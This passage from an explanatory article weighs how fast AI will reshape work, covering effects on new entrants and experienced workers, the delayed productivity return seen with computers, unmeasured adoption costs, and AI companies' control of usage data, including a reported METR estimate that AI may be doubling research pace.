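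| Who loses work | New entrants, through weaker hiring | Experienced workers too, in many occupations at once |

So far the last row supports the case for slow change, since the Stanford payroll data show employment of experienced workers holding steady. The measure in the first row started low but is rising faster than most forecasters expected. It is too early to judge the third row. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that computers took seven years to deliver their full return, and on the same timetable a company that bought its first chatbot subscription in 2023 will not reach that point until 2030. If the gains are plain in company accounts by 2028, the comparison with electricity will have failed.

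The fourth row bears most directly on whether agents can reorganise work by themselves, but hardly anybody collects the figures for it. Accountants record the cost of a subscription but not the months that managers spend deciding what to do with it.

The data for the second row exist, but AI companies own them. OpenAI has published detailed figures on its internal use, and Google has begun to do the same. Naam complains that Anthropic has released much less, and that it made METR black out the most telling evidence in a November 2026 report on whether AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Newsroom America, METR estimated in that report that AI might be doubling the pace.
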